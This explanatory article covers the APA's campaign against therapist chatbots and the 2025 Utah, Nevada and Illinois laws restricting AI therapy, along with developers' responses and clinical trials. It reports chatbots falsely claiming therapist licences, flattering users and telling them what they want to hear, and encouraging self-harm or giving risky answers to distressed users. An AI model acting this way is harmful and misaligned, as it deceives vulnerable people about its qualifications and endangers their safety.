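# The American Psychological Association under Arthur C. Evans Jr. and state laws restricting AI therapy

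## Professional licensing and the APA's case against therapist chatbots, to early 2025

The American Psychological Association (APA) is the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. Since late 2024 it has publicly argued that chatbots should not be presented as therapists, and in 2025 Utah, Nevada and Illinois became the first states to pass laws on AI systems that offer therapy. The dispute covers both mental-health chatbots, which companies build or market for emotional support or treatment, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. General-purpose chatbots are not built or marketed for that purpose, but many people discuss their personal problems with them.

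Arthur C. Evans Jr. has run the APA since March 2017. Before that, he led Philadelphia's behavioral health department for 12 years, according to Research!America's *Arthur C. Evans Jr., PhD*. In a statement to the Senate, Evans identified himself as chief executive of both the APA and APA Services, the companion organisation that does its lobbying. APA Services brought 186 psychologists and students to Congress for 236 meetings on one day in February 2026, according to the Colorado Psychological Association's *Federal Hill & Policy Update*. The Colorado association and its counterparts in other states are separate organisations from the APA, as is the American Psychiatric Association, whose members are physicians and which shares the APA's initials.

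The APA does not oppose AI as such. OpenAI announced a partnership with it in August 2026. A notice at the top of the APA's *Editorial Fellow* web page names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI. This support is relevant to the APA's criticism of chatbot makers, although Character.AI, the company it complained about most in early 2025, is not listed.

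### Titles and services

In the United States, the states decide who may work as a therapist. A state legislature passes a licensing law and sets up a board, which admits applicants, writes the detailed rules and disciplines licence holders who break them. The law can include two kinds of prohibition. Title protection allows only licence holders to use a title such as "psychologist". Under title protection alone, someone without a licence may still charge to listen to people's troubles, as long as she doesn't call herself a psychologist. Practice restriction bars anyone without a licence from diagnosing or treating people, whatever title they use.

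A software company can comply with a title rule by removing "psychologist" from a character's profile and stopping the model from claiming a degree, while otherwise selling the same product. California's AB 489 is a rule of this kind, and the California Board of Psychology (2026) lists it under deceptive terms and letters in the health professions. A practice restriction covers the conversation itself, so similar edits would not make the product compliant.

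### The APA's Model Act

Most of what the APA has written on licensing law is in its Model Act, a template for state legislatures that has no legal force until a state enacts it. The first version dates from 1955, when nine states licensed psychologists. By 1967, 32 did, and by 1977 every state and the District of Columbia had a licensing law. The APA revised the Act in 1967, 1987 and 2010, and has since released another revision for public comment, titled American Psychological Association's *Model Act for State Licensure of Psychology Professionals*.

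Section I of the draft prohibits any unlicensed person from claiming to be a psychologist or a "practitioner of psychology", a new title for people with master's degrees. It also prohibits any unlicensed person from practising psychology, "whether practicing as an individual, firm, partnership, corporation, agency, or other entity". Either offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine and possibly prison. The draft defines practice broadly, as services that apply psychological principles and methods to assess, prevent or treat behavioral or emotional problems. The definition applies whether or not anybody pays, so a free app would not be exempt on that ground.

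Under the exemptions, one of the two rules can apply without the other. Physicians, lawyers and other regulated professionals may offer services that overlap with psychology within their own field, as long as they do not call themselves psychologists or describe their services as "psychological". Clergy may counsel people on similar terms. For all of these groups, the draft works, in effect, as title protection. Another exemption lets a company provide psychological services without its own licence if the individual who performs them holds one or works under a psychologist's supervision. According to the commentary on that clause, licensure is about the individual who provides the service.

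The draft does not mention AI. The closest passage lets psychologists and the new master's-level practitioners order or use "digital therapeutics and digital tools" as part of treatment. The 2010 text had allowed "a legitimate use for technology-supported services, such as electronic or telephonic means", which presumably meant therapy by telephone or video. The American Psychological Association's marked-up comparison of the two versions strikes out that sentence. The newer passage goes further by accepting software as a treatment, but a licensed person decides when to use it.

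Section I, read literally, might already cover a therapy chatbot. The company behind the chatbot is a corporation, even though the program is not a "person", and the exemption for companies applies only where a licensed or supervised individual does the work. A defence lawyer would answer that the company sells a program and delivers no psychological services. That argument looks stronger for ChatGPT than for a product that takes users through a course of cognitive behavioral therapy. No court has had to decide, because Section I is draft language. Other groups have tried the same approach under existing state laws. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked the licensing boards and attorneys general of all 50 states to act against therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition accused the two companies of enabling unlicensed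 practice and said that some characters supplied fabricated licence numbers.

It is unclear whether the APA has adopted the revision. The draft leaves the adoption date blank. The APA took comments until March 11, 2026 and aimed to bring the text to its Council of Representatives, which makes the association's policy, by August, according to the minutes of CCTC (2026), a group of psychology's training councils. The Council does not appear to have voted on it in February (American Psychological Association, *February 2026 Council Meeting Highlights*, 2026). It was due to meet again on August 4 and 5 (Hupp, Borrego and Leffler, *Update from SCCAP Representatives to APA Council*, 2026), but there seems to be no public report of a vote at that meeting, so the last adoption on record is still the one in 2010.

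Much of the work on the revision has concerned degrees. SCCAP, the APA's division for clinical child psychology, reported that the Council approved principles for licensing people with master's degrees in August 2025. The training councils' minutes record difficulty in defining what a doctorate adds. Confusingly, the association of licensing boards, ASPPB (2026), has its own model act and took comments on a revision of it until September 28, 2026.

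The APA also does not appear to have written a model bill on AI therapy. Its Council took up a statement on AI in August 2024, according to *APA Council Meeting* (2024), a report by the American Psychology-Law Society. The APA has also testified to Congress on AI, and in November 2025 it issued a health advisory for the public (American Psychological Association, 2025). A state legislator who wanted to restrict AI therapy in early 2025 could borrow the APA's arguments and its general pattern for licensing, but apparently had no APA bill text on AI therapy to use.

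### The appeal to the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2024, Evans wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, on the APA's behalf (Harris, 2025). The letter asked the agency to investigate whether Character.AI and other chatbot companies were deceiving the public (Harrison Dupré, *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*). Evans objected that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared these products and that nobody required evidence that they were safe or effective. He allowed that they could be used responsibly alongside licensed psychologists.

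In February 2025 he made the case in person to an FTC panel. The fullest account is a New York Times report that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted. On Character.AI users create fictional characters or chat with characters that other people have made, and "therapists" and "psychologists" had become common there, often with claimed degrees from named universities. Evans cited two lawsuits against the company:

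- Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of using companion chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, said that one of them had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.
- J.F., a 17-year-old in Texas with autism, became violent towards his parents when they tried to limit his screen time. According to their suit he had confided in a fictional psychologist, which told him about the conflict: "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you".

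Evans said the chatbots relied on "algorithms that are antithetical to what a trained clinician would do". He said they failed to challenge a user's beliefs even when those beliefs became dangerous, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could have lost a licence or faced civil or criminal liability. He thought the new systems' realism made them riskier. Ten years earlier, it might have been clear to users that they were not talking to a person, but "today, it's not so obvious".

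Character.AI replied that every chat carried a reminder that characters are not real people, and that characters named "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" carried a further warning not to rely on them for professional advice. It said more than 80% of its users were adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both suits, answered that a disclaimer cannot do much when the conversation contradicts it. The FTC declined to comment on the discussion.

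Both cases rest on families' allegations in litigation, and two cases cannot show how often such harm occurs. They also do not isolate the effect of the title, since the remark to J.F. would have been as provocative from a character that called itself his friend. Evans was making two complaints, one about false credentials and one about bad treatment, and a law against deception fits the first much better. For example, that same month the FTC penalised DoNotPay for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" and barred the company from repeating the claim, a remedy aimed at the advertising.

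### How far the licensing argument reaches

Evans's appeal rests on the usual argument for licensing a profession, which starts from the premise that people who need therapy are badly placed to judge whether they are getting good therapy. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur in Utah, ran an experiment in which clinicians and ChatGPT responded to written scenes of couples in therapy and 830 people assessed which responses were more helpful. Overall, they rated ChatGPT's responses higher and described them as more "empathic" and "culturally competent". Hatch's team took this as a sign that chatbots would soon imitate therapists convincingly. A defender of licensing could instead conclude that lay people reward answers that feel good, and that feeling good is a poor test of treatment. Evans made a similar point in a June 2026 APA news release, calling widely available chatbots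 "supportive to a fault". The experiment cannot settle which reading is right, because it measured people's opinions of the responses and nobody in it received treatment.

Patients cannot check a practitioner's competence for themselves and have little but the title to rely on, so a false title does more damage than most false advertising. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) calls the result an "illusion of expertise".

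Finally, a chatbot has not met the requirements for a psychologist's title and has no licence that a board could revoke. Under the APA's draft, a psychologist must have a doctorate and the equivalent of two full-time years of supervised experience, and must pass a national examination. What patients tell her is privileged in court, with listed exceptions. The board can revoke her licence for endangering patients or making deceptive statements about her qualifications, and it must suspend her before any hearing if she seems an immediate danger.

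Families were suing Character.AI, and the FTC can penalise a company, so it is a little overstated to say that nobody answers for a chatbot. But users lack any check on the chatbot before their first conversation, and a public office whose job is to hear complaints about treatment and stop it quickly.

Even if every step of this argument is granted, it most directly supports a ban on the false claim. If the harm comes from misplaced trust in a title, banning false use of the title addresses it. A ban on the service needs a further premise, either that the software is unsafe however honestly a company labels it, or that nobody can hold it to account. The APA's own draft makes that premise hard to avoid, because it lets clergy counsel troubled people without a psychology licence and lets psychologists treat patients with software. In Senate testimony for the APA in September 2025, Prinstein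 (2025) also acknowledged that AI can expand access to behavioral health treatment. The APA can accept all this and still want a licensed person in charge, but it has to show that the software does harm when it works alone, which the lack of a licence does not establish.

There is some evidence that chatbots can do harm, even when a health organisation runs them. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after it gave users weight-loss tips. A study of conversations that users had posted on Reddit found chatbots encouraging suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. People noticed and reported these failures, but the overall rate is unknown. According to Fortune (2025), a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from the lab of the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, found that users had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use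 it. However, a human monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or lacked a basis in evidence, so the trial supports the use of supervised chatbots but provides little evidence about unsupervised ones. Jacobson called for larger studies and much greater caution.

Another approach would judge the software as a medical product instead of comparing it with a profession. Garcia, whose son's death the APA had cited, argued that chatbots meant for mental health should go through clinical trials and FDA oversight. Trials measure whether patients get better, for which a diploma is only indirect evidence. They suit scripted chatbots better than generative ones. Early therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa followed rules and scripts that professionals had helped write, and a reviewer could in principle read all of them. Generative systems produce unpredictable text, and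 their makers keep changing them, so a trial result for one version may not hold for the next.

Hatch worried about the country's acute shortage of providers, and said he could see at most 40 people a week in one-hour sessions. He thought it would be a mistake to let regulation dampen innovation, though he agreed that chatbots still needed human supervision to conduct therapy. A rule based on trials could allow that supervision to end once the evidence was good enough, but a strict practice restriction would require it whatever the results, because only people can be licensed.

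## What Utah, Nevada and Illinois enacted in 2025

Utah, the first of the three states to act, lets companies sell mental-health chatbots on certain conditions and does not require a licensed person in the conversation. Nevada banned AI systems built to do a therapist's work, and Illinois reserved therapy for licence holders. Laws like these were rare at the time. In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues searched all 50 states for bills on AI and health care introduced between January 2022 and May 19, 2025. Of 793 bills, they judged 143 relevant to mental health care, and only 28 of those mentioned it explicitly. By May 19, only Utah and New York had enacted any of the 28. Nevada's bill passed the state senate two days later, and Illinois's passed its senate the day after that.

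### Utah's conditions for selling a chatbot

Governor Spencer Cox signed HB 452 on March 25, 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025), and it took effect on May 7. The final text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), defines a mental-health chatbot by two tests. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person has with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The definition excludes programs that only play scripted meditations or only match people with human therapists.

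Under the "reasonable person" test, the law may still apply to a company that changes its marketing. The test might even cover ChatGPT, since a reasonable person could well believe that it helps with anxiety. But most ChatGPT conversations are nothing like therapy, and the statute does not address products with so many uses.

The chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI, not a human, before the user can use its features, at the start of any conversation after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. Someone who opens the app every day and never asks could see the notice only once.

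A supplier may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. It may pass health information to a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent, to the user's health plan at the user's request, or to a contractor who needs it to make the chatbot work. The ban covers all "user input", but the exceptions mention only health information. Read literally, the law would let a company whose chatbot runs on another firm's model send that firm the user's messages about health but no others, though presumably no regulator would enforce it that way.

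A chatbot may show advertisements in a conversation if it labels them as advertising and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what the user has typed to choose or tailor advertisements, or to decide whether to show one, unless that advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still recommend a particular licensed therapist.

The director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. If the division goes to court, the judge can impose a fine up to the same limit, issue an injunction and order the company to give up money it made from the violation. Each breach of such an order carries a fine of up to $5,000.

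HB 452 also creates an affirmative defence, a set of facts that frees a company from liability if the company can prove them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* lists it under the bill's enforcement but doesn't mention how narrow it is. The defence applies only to actions under two subsections of Utah's licensing code, on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, which include practising a licensed occupation without a licence. A company that qualifies can therefore use it against a charge that its chatbot practises therapy illegally, but not against a charge that the chatbot conceals that it is AI or that the company sells users' data.

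To qualify, the company must write a safety policy, file it with the state, pay a fee and follow the policy. It must also keep documentation of the underlying models, the training data, how it handles users' data, its compliance with federal health privacy rules and its continuing work on accuracy, fairness and safety. The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it cannot do, and describe 15 procedures. These include procedures to ensure that licensed therapists take part in development and review, that users can report harmful conversations, that the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and that it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

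The hardest of the 15 is probably the requirement to test, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed professional would. The statute sets no method for measuring either risk. It also has no approval step, so a filed policy is not evidence that the state has found the chatbot safe. Still, this approach is closer to judging the software as a product than to licensing, and a company could in principle qualify with no human supervising the conversations.

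### Nevada's rules for companies, schools and clinicians

Governor Joe Lombardo signed AB 406 on June 5, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), and its rules applied from July 1. Section 7 of the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars anyone who operates or provides an AI system from stating or implying that the system can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, or that users can get such care by talking to it. They also may not call the system a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist, doctor or anything similar, or knowingly program it to make such claims.

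Section 7 first restricts the use of professional titles for software, then restricts practice as well. A provider may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it. The phrase "specifically programmed" probably excludes general-purpose chatbots, even when a user persuades one to conduct something very like a therapy session.

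An exemption for self-help protects any "advertisement, statement or representation" for self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. It does not mention programming, so a company could lawfully advertise a product that it may not lawfully supply.

Section 7 also prohibits people without credentials from presenting themselves as qualified to provide this care, including by using the title "counselor". The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education* (2025) record that Kyle Hillman, executive director of the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, told the committee that the bill exempted clergy. The enacted text has no such exemption, so a pastor who calls herself a counselor would have to argue that she isn't claiming to offer professional mental health care.

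Under Section 2, public schools may not use AI to do the mental-health work of school counselors, psychologists and social workers. The state's Department of Education must write a policy on how those employees may use AI when they counsel pupils, including a method for checking its accuracy and efficacy. Depending on what the department allows, a school psychologist could have more freedom to use AI than one in private practice.

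Section 8 bars other clinicians, including psychiatrists and trainees, from using AI "in connection with" care they provide directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes. An earlier version would have required them to check the accuracy of everything AI produced for these tasks. Senator Robin Titus, a family doctor, called that an overreach at the hearing, and the enacted text requires the check only for billing and session notes.

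Each violation of Section 7 can bring a fine of up to $15,000. The Division of Public and Behavioral Health investigates and may sue to collect it. A clinician who violates Section 8 faces discipline by her licensing board instead, and the rule for schools carries no fine.

### Illinois reserves therapy for licence holders

Governor JB Pritzker signed HB 1806, now Public Act 104-0054, on August 1, 2025, and it took effect the same day. DLA Piper (2025) dates the signing to August 4, when the state announced it. The law firm noted that the act covers more than AI. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence",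 but it also applies to unlicensed human therapists.

Much depends on the definition of therapy in Section 10, which is services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. Yoga classes and meditation apps may well improve people's mental health, and that is often why people pay for them. Section 35 exempts three things:

- religious counselling, if it is explicitly faith-based and nobody presents it as therapy
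- peer support, meaning encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people who have lived with mental illness or addiction themselves
- self-help and educational materials that anyone can get, as long as they do not "purport to offer" therapy

A chatbot may not count as "materials". Even if it does, an app that promises to improve its users' mental health arguably purports to offer therapy as the act defines it. But a court would probably read "improve" alongside "diagnose" and "treat" and limit it to clinical work. Representative Bob Morgan, the bill's sponsor, seems to have intended this narrower meaning, since he said Illinoisans would keep their "relaxation and calming apps".

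The list of licensed professionals is also puzzling. It covers clinical psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and several others, then ends with any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". The original bill included physicians and behavior analysts, but committee amendments removed both, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *HB1806* (2025). Read literally, the act forbids psychiatrists to offer psychotherapy, because they are physicians and so don't count as a "licensed professional". More likely, legislators wanted to spare physicians the limits on AI, which bind only licensed professionals. But Section 35 contains no exemption for physicians, so the text doesn't rule out the literal reading.

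Section 15 lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they take full responsibility for the results. Administrative support covers tasks that "do not involve communication", such as scheduling and billing, although the act's examples include drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes preparing therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, though it is unclear how a therapist could track one client through anonymised data.

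Section 20 also sets out four things that a licensed professional may not let AI do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans, unless the professional reviews and approves them
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapeutic communication means any interaction in a "clinical or professional setting" intended to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health concerns, and it includes reassuring someone in distress. A psychologist who gave her clients a chatbot to use between sessions would therefore probably break the law, even if she read every transcript. She could argue that a client's phone at home is not a professional setting. The APA's draft Model Act, by contrast, would let psychologists order digital tools as part of treatment.

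A House committee amendment added the ban on detecting emotions, which applies even if the professional checks the result. Software that scanned a recorded session for signs of suicidal thinking would probably violate the ban.

If a professional uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the session, she must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must consent in writing and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. *Villivalam law to safeguard residents from use of AI in mental health*, a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, describes the duty more broadly, as notifying the patient if AI "is used in any way", but the act does not require notice for some uses, such as scheduling software.

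Section 25 makes clients' records and communications confidential, as an existing Illinois law on mental health records requires. Under Section 30, the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which licenses professionals in Illinois, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. It sets the amount based on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

### One app and one psychologist under all three laws

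Suppose a company sells a generative chatbot that talks with people about low mood and suggests exercises, such as writing down a gloomy thought and testing it against the evidence. The company first advertises the chatbot as an "AI therapist", then renames it a "self-care chatbot" without changing the software.

Utah's HB 452 allows the company to sell the app under either label. The "AI therapist" is plainly a mental-health chatbot, so the rules on disclosure, data and advertising apply. The state might also accuse the company of unlicensed practice, in which case a filed policy would be useful. Under the new name, the same rules apply if a reasonable person would still believe that the app helps people manage a mental health condition. Whether low mood is such a condition is debatable.

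The name "AI therapist" alone violates Nevada law. The new name fixes that, but the law also restricts how the product is programmed, and the exercise is a standard technique of cognitive behavioral therapy. The company would argue that it offers self-help and that teaching people to write down their thoughts doesn't require a clinician's licence. It could also quote Hillman, who assured the senators that people could still use "friend bots or companion bots or wellness bots". His assurance is some evidence of what the supporters intended, but it isn't in the statute.

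Illinois prohibits the "AI therapist" too, because no licensed professional conducts the sessions. The "self-care chatbot" is lawful if it counts as self-help material, or if "improve" has the narrow meaning Morgan seems to have intended. Shumate and colleagues warned that developers might avoid state laws by marketing their products as wellness tools. In this example, the new label clearly removes the advertising violation in Nevada, but the company would still have to win a legal argument in both Nevada and Illinois.

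Utah's HB 452 does not apply to a psychologist who uses AI to transcribe her sessions, because a transcription program holds no conversation with the client. A separate Utah law requires licensed professionals to disclose generative AI in some situations, but it concerns clients who interact with the AI. Utah's AI office offers therapists a 54-page guide to good practice, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

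In Nevada, a therapist may use AI to organise and manage notes, but must review the result herself. The statute does not mention transcribing a session or drafting notes from it, although its list of permitted tasks is open-ended. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV), says that drafting is allowed and strongly recommends getting the client's informed consent, which the law does not require. In Illinois, she must give the client written notice, get written consent and switch off any feature that detects emotions. The consent rule would not apply to a psychiatrist there, because the act does not list physicians among the professionals it covers.

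The maximum fines for three violations are as follows.

| State | Maximum per violation | Three violations | Who imposes the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | $2,500 | $7,500 | The Division of Consumer Protection or a court |
| Nevada | $15,000 | $45,000 | A court, if the Division of Public and Behavioral Health sues |
| Illinois | $10,000 | $30,000 | IDFPR, after a hearing |

None of the three laws defines what counts as one violation. It could be each advertisement, user, conversation or day on the market. If each user counts, an app with 1,000 users in a state risks fines of up to $2.5 million in Utah, $15 million in Nevada and $10 million in Illinois. If a whole advertising campaign counts as one violation, the company risks only one fine. A psychologist who transcribes three clients' sessions without consent could owe Illinois $30,000, but in Nevada her licensing board would handle the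 case.

### Sponsors and lobbyists

Representative Jefferson Moss and Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored the Utah bill. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did much of the groundwork and brought interested groups together to discuss mental-health chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under a programme that relaxes rules for companies testing AI, the state had also made an agreement with the supplier of a chatbot for students, and that experience helped shape the bill.

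Social workers took the lead in Nevada and Illinois. Assemblymembers Jovan Jackson and Hanadi Nadeem sponsored Nevada's AB 406, but NASW's Nevada chapter says it "led the charge" and its members helped draft the bill. At the Senate hearing on May 7, the chapter's lobbyist, Tessyn Opferman, and Hillman presented the bill before Jackson arrived. They accepted two changes to its definitions from TechNet, a technology industry group. School boards, school superintendents and a children's charity spoke in favour, and the minutes record no testimony against. The bill passed the Assembly 42–0 and the Senate 20–1, according to FastDemocracy's *Makes various changes relating to health* (2025). Titus apparently cast the only no vote, as the name is missing from the yes votes.

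HB 1806 was "an initiative of NASW-IL", the association's Illinois chapter, according to the chapter's *IL State Rep. Bob Morgan’s Ban on AI Therapists Secures Bipartisan Support*. Morgan sponsored it in the House, where it passed 105–0, and Ram Villivalam sponsored it in the Senate, where it passed 56–0. Hillman also worked on this bill, as the chapter's director of legislative affairs. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) names him as a lobbyist for both states' bills. At the Nevada hearing, he said the same legislation was moving through the Illinois legislature and had been introduced in Louisiana.

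Supporters argued mainly that the laws would protect patients, but they also said openly that the laws would protect providers. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) says that the act will protect patients while "also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers. Hillman told the Nevada senators that "we are also protecting licensed professionals". A profession that asks a state to ban its competitors has an obvious interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

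No public record seems to show that the APA drafted, sponsored or lobbied for any of the three bills, or that the psychological associations of Utah, Nevada or Illinois took a position on them. The Illinois announcement credits IDFPR, legislators and the social workers, and the list of people at the Nevada Senate hearing names no psychological association. One of these groups may still have registered support with a committee or helped privately.

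Shumate and colleagues complained that clinicians had mostly stayed out of the debate over state bills, and that the American Psychiatric Association and the APA had issued mainly limited position statements. They overlooked the social workers, clinicians who helped write two of these laws. Their criticism describes the APA's record in the states more accurately. In February 2025, the APA urged legislators in general to adopt safeguards, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*. In the Associated Press story that September, after all three laws had taken effect, Vaile Wright, who oversees health care innovation at the APA, called for federal regulation. She suggested limits on marketing and addictive design, mandatory disclosure that a chatbot is not a medical provider, and a duty to track and report users' suicidal thoughts.

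## Objections from developers and the replies, from August 2025

In response to the new laws, Slingshot AI blocked people in Illinois from its chatbot app, Ash, and asked them to complain to their legislators. Earkick, another chatbot maker, left its app available there but stopped calling it a counselor.

### What Slingshot and Earkick did

Slingshot's founders, Neil Parikh and Daniel Cahn, raised $93 million and released Ash in July 2025 after testing it with 50,000 people, according to Tech Brew (2025). They marketed it as the "first AI designed for therapy". Within weeks, the Illinois act prohibited companies from offering AI therapy. People in Illinois who tried to set up a profile then saw a message that the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). By September, Slingshot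 was using the message to urge them to email their legislators, arguing that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash and left "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday.

Slingshot AI has since moved away from the word "therapy". In slides for the FDA, it called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles and asked the agency to apply its existing guidance on general wellness products, which is much less strict than its rules for medical devices. But in January 2026 the company told British users that it was withdrawing Ash because the app might break the rules there. Aguilar (2026) explained in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that British regulators leave little room for products that claim to be for wellness only.

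By June 2026 Slingshot AI was calling its app *Ash* "AI for Mental Health" in its app-store listing. The company promised "professional guidance" and the "therapeutic style that you need right now". It also warned that Ash does not replace treatment, is not for crises and "sometimes makes things up". The listing had no notice for people in Illinois.

Karin Andrea Stephan, chief executive of the chatbot company Earkick, told the Associated Press that the company had at first avoided the word "therapist". After users put the word in their reviews, Earkick adopted it so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025 the company changed "Your empathetic AI counselor" on its website to "chatbot for self care". Users can set up a panic button that calls someone they trust, and the chatbot nudges them towards a therapist if their mental health worsens. Earkick does not call the police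 if someone mentions self-harm.

*New Laws, Same Mission* (Stephan and Bay, 2025), a paper on Earkick's website, welcomed regulation and said that the company could quickly change its wording or switch off features in particular states. It also said that the app detects users' emotions to fill in their mood journals. The Illinois ban on detecting emotions binds licensed professionals, so it probably does not apply to this feature. A disclaimer at the foot of the page still calls the product "Earkick AI Therapist". Nevada's law bars that name, and the disclaimer's statement that the product is not a licensed psychologist probably does not help Earkick comply.

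### Banning Ash and leaving ChatGPT

Slingshot mainly objects that the laws stop apps built for mental health but leave general-purpose chatbots alone. An Ash user made the same argument in a letter that Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, published before the governor signed the bill. The user wrote that therapy and support groups had not helped with the grief that came at two in the morning after their mother died of cancer, and that about 1,500 Illinois residents had used Ash.

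Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, said OpenAI engineers had told him that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support, according to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*. That would be 40 to 80 million people. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, found that young people mostly turn to ChatGPT, even though specialised apps exist.

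The APA's Vaile Wright largely agrees with Slingshot on this point. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, she said that bans like Illinois's do not address people going to ChatGPT and Character.AI for support. She said these products keep users by telling them what they want to hear, which is "the antithesis of therapy".

Kyle Hillman, the social workers' lobbyist, replied that anyone who opened a shop and falsely claimed to be a clinical social worker would "be shut down quickly", The Express Tribune reported. This is a good reason to stop a company from selling a fake therapist, but it doesn't address the worry that people who lose Ash will use something worse.

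It is hard to say whether ChatGPT is worse. Slingshot's slides for the FDA describe a test in which a user has lost a job and a partner and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. An unnamed general-purpose chatbot offers sympathy, then names the Willis Tower and gives its height, while Ash first asks about thoughts of self-harm. But Slingshot chose that example, and when researchers gave a therapy chatbot a similar message about New York bridges, it gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge, according to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*. Many small therapy apps also run on models from OpenAI or its competitors, and some of their founders told KFF Health News they worried that their apps would inherit those models' flaws.

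*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published safety tests and studied 20,000 real conversations. It argued that the usual tests are small and simulated, and that nobody knows how well they match what users type. The criticism is fair, but four of the six authors work for Slingshot, so other researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on it to compare products.

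Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of benefits in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots improved scores on a standard depression questionnaire compared with no chatbot, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Neither chatbot produced a statistically significant improvement in anxiety or well-being, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

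The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for ChatMind. Only 39% of the people assigned to ChatMind completed all their sessions, against 62% of those assigned to ChatGPT. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. That matters because ChatGPT was then running mostly on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that people in "fragile psychiatric situations" can get worse when they use a model like it. A chatbot could help most mildly unhappy people a little and still be dangerous for a few others, and a trial of this size would not detect that danger.

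### Proof of safety and the Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth psychologist whose lab built Therabot, told the Associated Press that Illinois had no clear way for developers to show that an app is safe and effective. He worried about how strict bans would affect careful developers.

His team's trial, published in March 2025, is the best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can treat people. It recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

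The results below come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's outside review of the paper. The depression questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27, and a fall of five points or more counts as clinically meaningful.

| Condition | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, average fall in score | 6.13 with Therabot, 2.63 on the waiting list | 7.93 with Therabot, 4.22 on the waiting list |
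| Anxiety, effect size against the waiting list | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Weight concerns, effect size against the waiting list | 0.82 | 0.63 |

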